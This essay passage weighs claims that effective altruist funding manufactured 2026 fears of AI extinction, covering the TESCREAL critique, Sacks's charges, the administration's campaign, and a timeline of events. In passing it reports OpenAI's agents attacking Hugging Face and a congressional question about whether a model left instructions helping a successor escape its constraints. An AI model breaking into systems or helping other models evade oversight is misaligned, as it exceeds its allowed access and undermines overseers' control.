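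Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic make the capture argument plausible, and much of the network's work depended on the companies' cooperation. Evaluators need access to models, which companies can refuse. The companies refused to give the British government their models' weights, and a nonprofit, which cannot make laws, has even less leverage.

The defence is that the network's grantees supported rules that industry opposed. The best example is again SB 1047, which the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $5.2 million in late 2022. OpenAI fought the bill and Anthropic at first opposed it. An organisation that was simply doing the companies' bidding would not have spent a year promoting it. The safety groups also campaigned against the Trahan draft, opposing the override that the industry wanted most.

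This defence is a better reply to the charge of subservience than to Miotti's underlying complaint. SB 1047 would have let companies keep building more powerful models as long as they documented their precautions. Someone who believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone can consider that far too weak, even though OpenAI thought it too strict. Some people in the network did want to halt development, but the proposals that came closest to becoming law, from Biden's reporting rule to SB 53, were all written on the assumption that the companies would continue.

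Wei and colleagues recommend that universities and civil society get funding that doesn't depend on industry. Open Philanthropy was one of the few donors rich enough to provide this on a large scale, and it funded people who opposed the companies over SB 1047. But its main donor had invested in Anthropic, so its funding was also partly tied to the industry.

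## The argument from origins: is the concern an ideology or a manufactured campaign?

Some critics try to discredit the fear of extinction by explaining where it came from. On the left, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ideas behind it to eugenics. On the right, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, attributes the fear to money from a few billionaires. By September 2026 senior Trump officials were attacking effective altruism by name. Both accounts get some of the history right, but a belief's origins are usually poor evidence about whether it is true.

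### What a claim's history can show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea that benzene molecules form a ring from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream isn't good evidence about benzene, but chemists could test the idea, and Kekulé was right about the ring. Joseph Carlsmith wrote his six premises about power-seeking AI at Open Philanthropy, but that doesn't make any of them false, and anyone can examine them.

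A source's interests do matter when people have to take the source's word. Most senators can't judge for themselves whether a machine would seek power, so they depend on testimony. Suppose a senator thinks a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real, and then an expert warns her about it. If he would give a warning in 80 per cent of cases where a danger is real and 20 per cent of cases where it isn't, her estimate should rise to about 31 per cent. But if his salary comes from a donor who likes warnings, and he would therefore give one in 95 per cent of the real cases and 90 per cent of the false ones, her estimate should rise only to about 10.5 per cent.

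The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the limit of this kind of criticism. Learning about the expert's salary gives the senator reason to discount nearly all of his warning. It does not take her below the 10 per cent she started with, because a warning he would give whether or not the danger was real provides almost no evidence either way. To go lower, she would need evidence against the danger itself.

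### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the online journal First Monday in 2024. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements or beliefs, which the writer Ozy Brennan explains in a critical reply, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely.
- **Extropianism:** people should settle space and create, or become, many new kinds of mind.
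- **Singularitarianism:** people will build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- **Cosmism:** nearly the same as extropianism, in Brennan's view.
- **Rationalism:** the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky.
- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism**, which much of the network shares.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, says the values behind much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Gebru and Torres think that the eugenicists' racism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those building AGI, and that they use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

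They describe two waves of eugenics. In the first, reformers and governments tried to control who had children. In the second, which includes transhumanism, enthusiasts hoped to improve people directly with new technology. Globaia, which has turned the paper into a reference guide, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised it, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on the paper, adds that the bundle relies on the first eugenicists' ideas about IQ.

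Some of these links are real. Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, which supplied the standard definition, has a short passage on "dysgenic" pressures, the old worry that less intelligent people have more children. He thought other developments would make the problem irrelevant long before it mattered. Still, people whose grandparents were targets of eugenics have good reason to ask who is defining humanity's "potential".

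However, the paper is mainly about the race to build AGI and less about the warnings. In its notes on the paper, Globaia stresses that many people who work on AI are unaware of these ideologies and that not everyone associated with them accepts all the views. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some AI ethicists apply the critique more broadly and think these ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of research on alignment. The moral complaint may have some force. The intellectual one commits the genetic fallacy unless someone can show that a step in the argument depends on a eugenic premise, and none of the six steps in Carlsmith's argument does.

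The bundle is also too broad to explain the fear. Torres and Gebru include both Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen, though Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Brennan compares the two men to Democrats and Republicans, who would seem very alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. Brennan considers the label useful for pointing out such shared assumptions to outsiders. But a shared ideology can't explain why Yudkowsky expects extinction while Andreessen expects paradise.

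Brennan thinks the dispute over AI risk is a disagreement about facts. If you expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years, you worry more about AI than about the climate, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That is nearly right when the estimated risk is 10 per cent, but it would be wrong for a risk of one in a billion, which matters only to someone who gives enormous weight to future lives. Brennan replies that hardly anyone has rearranged their life around odds like those.

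Torres's views are good evidence that a person can reach the conclusion without holding the ideology. Torres used to be a longtermist and now rejects the whole bundle, but supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres writes that if advanced technologies continue to develop at their current rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if".

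The paper's best argument is about safety testing and doesn't depend on its claims about eugenics. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres write that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Many alignment researchers believe something similar, although they usually conclude that somebody should invent better tests.

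*Views on AI aren't binary* records a simpler argument, based on class, that rich people think about extinction because AI is unlikely to harm them "unless everyone else on the planet" suffers first. This may well explain why a billionaire donor finds extinction more interesting than biased welfare software, and it is a good reason to consult other people about priorities. But the donor's wealth doesn't make extinction any less likely.

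### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, Sacks wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had produced Americans' distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes Sacks's evidence, which came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies technology culture. She had mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium, and traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried. Together they had given more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest source. She concluded that the movement was "top down".

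The total is plausible, given how much Open Philanthropy alone had spent by mid-2023. But Sacks also claimed that this "propaganda money" had changed what Americans think, citing polls in which 83 per cent of people in China but only 39 per cent in the United States saw more benefit than harm in AI. The polls are weak evidence for that claim, because China's government controls the press and its people have seen new technology arrive alongside rapidly rising incomes. Chinese people might be more optimistic than Americans even if Moskovitz had given nothing.

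Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of both parties acknowledged. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave a better answer. He said the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map share a vocabulary but do not necessarily coordinate, and that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about. He also pointed out that a risk does not become less serious because some rich people believe in it.

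Sacks's own testimony also warrants caution, because his firm, Craft Ventures, invests in technology companies and he has long wanted light regulation. Like the donors' money, his investments are a reason to check his claims, but not a reason to think them false.

### The campaign of September 2026

The administration took up the theme after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and "the whole thing is a hoax". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy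 to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) adds that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric".

Sympathetic news outlets looked into the funding. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reported critics' accusations of a coordinated campaign and said Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was considering a $1 billion push on AI. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as "the enemy".

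In late September a memo against the movement began circulating in the White House. AFP later called it a White House memo in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026). But Curi and Caputo, who obtained a copy, report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (2026) that its author was a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House. The memo is therefore evidence of what Trump's allies thought would persuade him, but not of official policy.

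The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo lists abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds among the movement's concerns. It names Dario Amodei as one of the people who built the network, but doesn't tie him to any of those concerns. His sister Daniela had told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism".

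Much of this argument is about whether effective altruists are likeable. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of them leaned left, about 69 per cent were men, and the average age was 32. These facts could justify some suspicion when effective altruists recommend a policy that the left already wanted, but they have no bearing on whether people can control a machine cleverer than they are.

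The administration's one argument that didn't depend on anyone's character was that slowing down would let China win the AI race. People can judge that claim about a policy's consequences whatever they think of those who worry about AI risk. Officials had also acted as though some of the danger was real. According to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*, a Democratic congressman pointed out that the administration had used export controls to restrain two of Anthropic's models over security concerns. The administration could fear hackers and still consider a robot takeover a hoax, but by restricting the models it conceded that advanced AI can be dangerous.

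Some Democrats dislike the movement as well. One donor to the party told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and dangerous, though he too had an investment to protect, in an AI company.

### Was the alarm of 2026 coordinated?

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed accusation. Its writers claimed to have found a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. They relied on this sequence of events:

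- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.
- **23 July:** Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require "kill switches" for AI models. Anthropic ranked second on his list of campaign contributors.
- **28 July:** Staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with organisational support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.
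- **26 August:** METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, published a 91-page report on the July attack.
- **Early September:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused OpenAI and his employer of "gambling with our lives".
- **12 September:** Dario Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing AI development, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed within hours.

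The writers then documented links between the people involved. One of Guidelight's leaders had worked for a philanthropic group that took money from Bankman-Fried. METR's founder had started an effective altruism society at Exeter University. Tallinn's fund supported Encode. Several people had accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, which anyone can open for free.

Most of these links are probably accurate, but they are weak evidence of a plan. The network has trained or funded a large share of the people who study dangerous AI, so almost any competent investigation of the July attack would have involved some of them, whether or not there was a plan. The same method would tie The Stanford Review to both sides. Peter Thiel, who co-founded the paper, was once the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and Sacks edited it as a student. Neither link is a good reason to think the paper is working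 for either side.

The evidence about Coxon's resignation is better. According to The Stanford Review, the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his statement. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet within 15 minutes three accounts had reposted him, including those of Encode's general counsel and Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster of AI catastrophe. These people almost certainly knew in advance, so some of the publicity was probably coordinated. That is normal when someone leaves a famous company to make a public accusation, because a newspaper needs time to check the story and allies who know about a statement will share it.

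This falls well short of showing that a single plan lay behind the whole summer. The planners could not have arranged the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out. They would also have needed help from Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who were bitter rivals, and would have had to accept a resignation statement that accused Amodei's company of endangering everyone. More likely, people who already agreed with each other saw an opportunity and improvised a campaign, as gun control groups do after a shooting. Brennan made this point about earlier accusations, writing that it "isn't a dark conspiracy for a movement to try to achieve its goals".

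Lieu's donations from Anthropic should be disclosed, as should the ties of the fellows in Washington. But he introduced his bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and any congressman might react within two days to news that an AI had broken into a company.

The accusers write that the proposed slowdown could very well reduce existential risk, and they don't say the warnings are wrong. They suspect the network of hiding its "ultimate motives" but don't describe them.

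### Would officials have worried without the network?

At an effective altruism conference in October 2026, the geneticist Nadav Brandes told AFP that without the movement's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously" (Khaleej Times carried the report). Sacks would agree, but he would mean it as a criticism. If they are right, the movement is responsible for the fear in Congress.

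Coxon's resignation is a useful test because others had given much the same warning before him, to far smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares how many views their posts received. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about 1 million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. The network existed and was well funded throughout, so its existence can't explain why Coxon's warning spread so much further.

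Lichtenberg offers two explanations. The first is that Coxon was addressing people who already disliked the industry because they were angry about data centres, which many blame for higher electricity bills. Public opinion turned against data centres in polls in February and March 2026, and by September 64 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them quickly was not a good thing. In the first three months of the year, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion.

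The second is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of people who saw Coxon's post is no better evidence about AI than the names of those who helped him publicise it.

Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz responded by calling the risk "scary as hell". Two years earlier he had accused RAND of an outsized role in Biden's executive order, and he is not plausibly part of the network. House Democrats had already asked OpenAI in August whether one of its models had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints, Stanciuc reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026).

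Representative Greg Casar, one of those Democrats, is the clearest case of direct influence. The blogger thezvi, who shares the worry about extinction, reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Casar came to accept the risk through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Casar later joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing to ban superintelligence. He adopted a position that the book argued for and that he probably would not have reached on his own. That counts as influence by the test applied to RAND, though it was exerted openly, through a published book.

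Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. thezvi quotes a New York magazine report that he went to Washington in September to meet one representative, and about six came in and out of the room, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" Members of Congress now wanted these meetings, but the man they were questioning came from the oldest organisation in the network.

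Others reacted to the attack on Hugging Face without relying on any theory of extinction. Public Citizen, Indivisible, Climate Defenders and dozens more groups asked Congress to investigate it. FedScoop reports that they blamed OpenAI's choices in designing and testing the system. Representative Jay Obernolte used the attack to ask for more money for the federal testing centre.

By 16 September, both camps had signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories said the most advanced AI systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for binding government safety standards, independent audits, and protection for state laws. They included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public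 Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, none of which grew out of the network.

| Event in 2026 | What the network contributed | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | METR and Redwood investigated afterwards | OpenAI's agents carried it out; OpenAI disclosed it |
| Staff letter on pacing AI | Encode and Guidelight helped organise it | More than 1,100 staff signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist |
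| Coxon's resignation | Allies spread his statement within minutes | Public anger about data centres; Cruz's reaction |
| Casar's conversion | Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book | The July attack gave him an occasion to act |
| Letter to the Senate | Safety groups signed | Consumer, democracy and family groups signed too |

The attack on Hugging Face would have alarmed Congress even if effective altruism had never existed, and by 2026 such incidents were coming from the companies. Without the effective altruist network, members would probably have treated the attack as a dangerous new kind of computer crime. The idea that it might be an early sign of something that could end humanity had come from philosophers, forums and nonprofits over two decades. Brandes therefore exaggerates, though his claim would be closer to the truth if it covered only the fear of extinction.

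### What the public thinks

A Politico poll in September 2026 found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Forlini. David Shor, a Democratic pollster quoted by thezvi, found that 64 per cent of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival, though respondents could agree with that without expecting AI to destroy humanity. A larger share, 80 per cent, expected widespread job losses within five to ten years.

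When Shor asked voters how important various issues were, AI came 22nd out of 39, about level with crime. But its importance had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. Sacks's theory explains this jump poorly, because the donors had been spending steadily for a decade. A viral resignation after a summer of AI break-ins is a better explanation. The money may still have mattered earlier, by ensuring that someone was ready to explain the news.

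Forlini notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its attacks. The attacks may have given effective altruism free publicity, but they came in the same weeks as Coxon's statement and the company heads' warnings, so the polls can't show which of these changed public opinion.

### How effective altruists replied

In November, AFP asked leading effective altruists about criticism from the New York Post, which had called them a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller, which had called them an "AI Doomsday Cartel". Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said their ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He saw the attention as a chance to explain the movement and said attendance at its October conference in New York showed that it was recovering from Bankman-Fried's fraud.

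Robinson denied that effective altruism *is* AI safety, saying that global health and development had received much more of its money for many years. If so, that spending is evidence against the claim that the movement exists to frighten people about AI. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it was good that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

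These are sensible replies to the charge of being a cult, but they do less to answer the complaint about concentrated money. A movement can have no leader and still depend on one or two donors for most of its work on AI. Hoeijmakers's critics had been saying for three years that effective altruism was influencing the world, and Khaleej Times also quotes him as saying that it is now "actually really influencing the world".

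### Inquiries into the money

Congress investigated the funding of opposition to AI in 2026, but no formal inquiry into Moskovitz, Tallinn or Coefficient Giving had become public by the autumn. The public inquiries were about other donors. On 22 September two Republican committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service to examine a network around Neville Roy Singham, a billionaire based in Shanghai. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) reports their claim that the network had moved $278 million into American advocacy groups, some of which campaigned against data centres. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries' Efforts* announces a similar request to the FBI and the president's science advisers about foreign influence.

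The data-centre case also shows what evidence of a manufactured campaign looks like. In June OpenAI banned accounts, probably run from China, whose operators posed as Americans, hid their sponsor and used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres. Even then, as RedState acknowledges, OpenAI said the operators were exploiting existing arguments about energy prices, and it did not describe ordinary opponents as foreign agents. Nobody has produced similar evidence about the effective altruists, who mostly campaign under their own names and whose largest donor publishes many of its grants.

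A committee with the power to demand documents could find out more, for example by asking Encode for any messages it exchanged with Coxon before he resigned. If the messages showed that Encode had planned the resignation, members of Congress would have good reason to trust Encode less. But they would still need OpenAI to tell them whether its model had left instructions for the next model.
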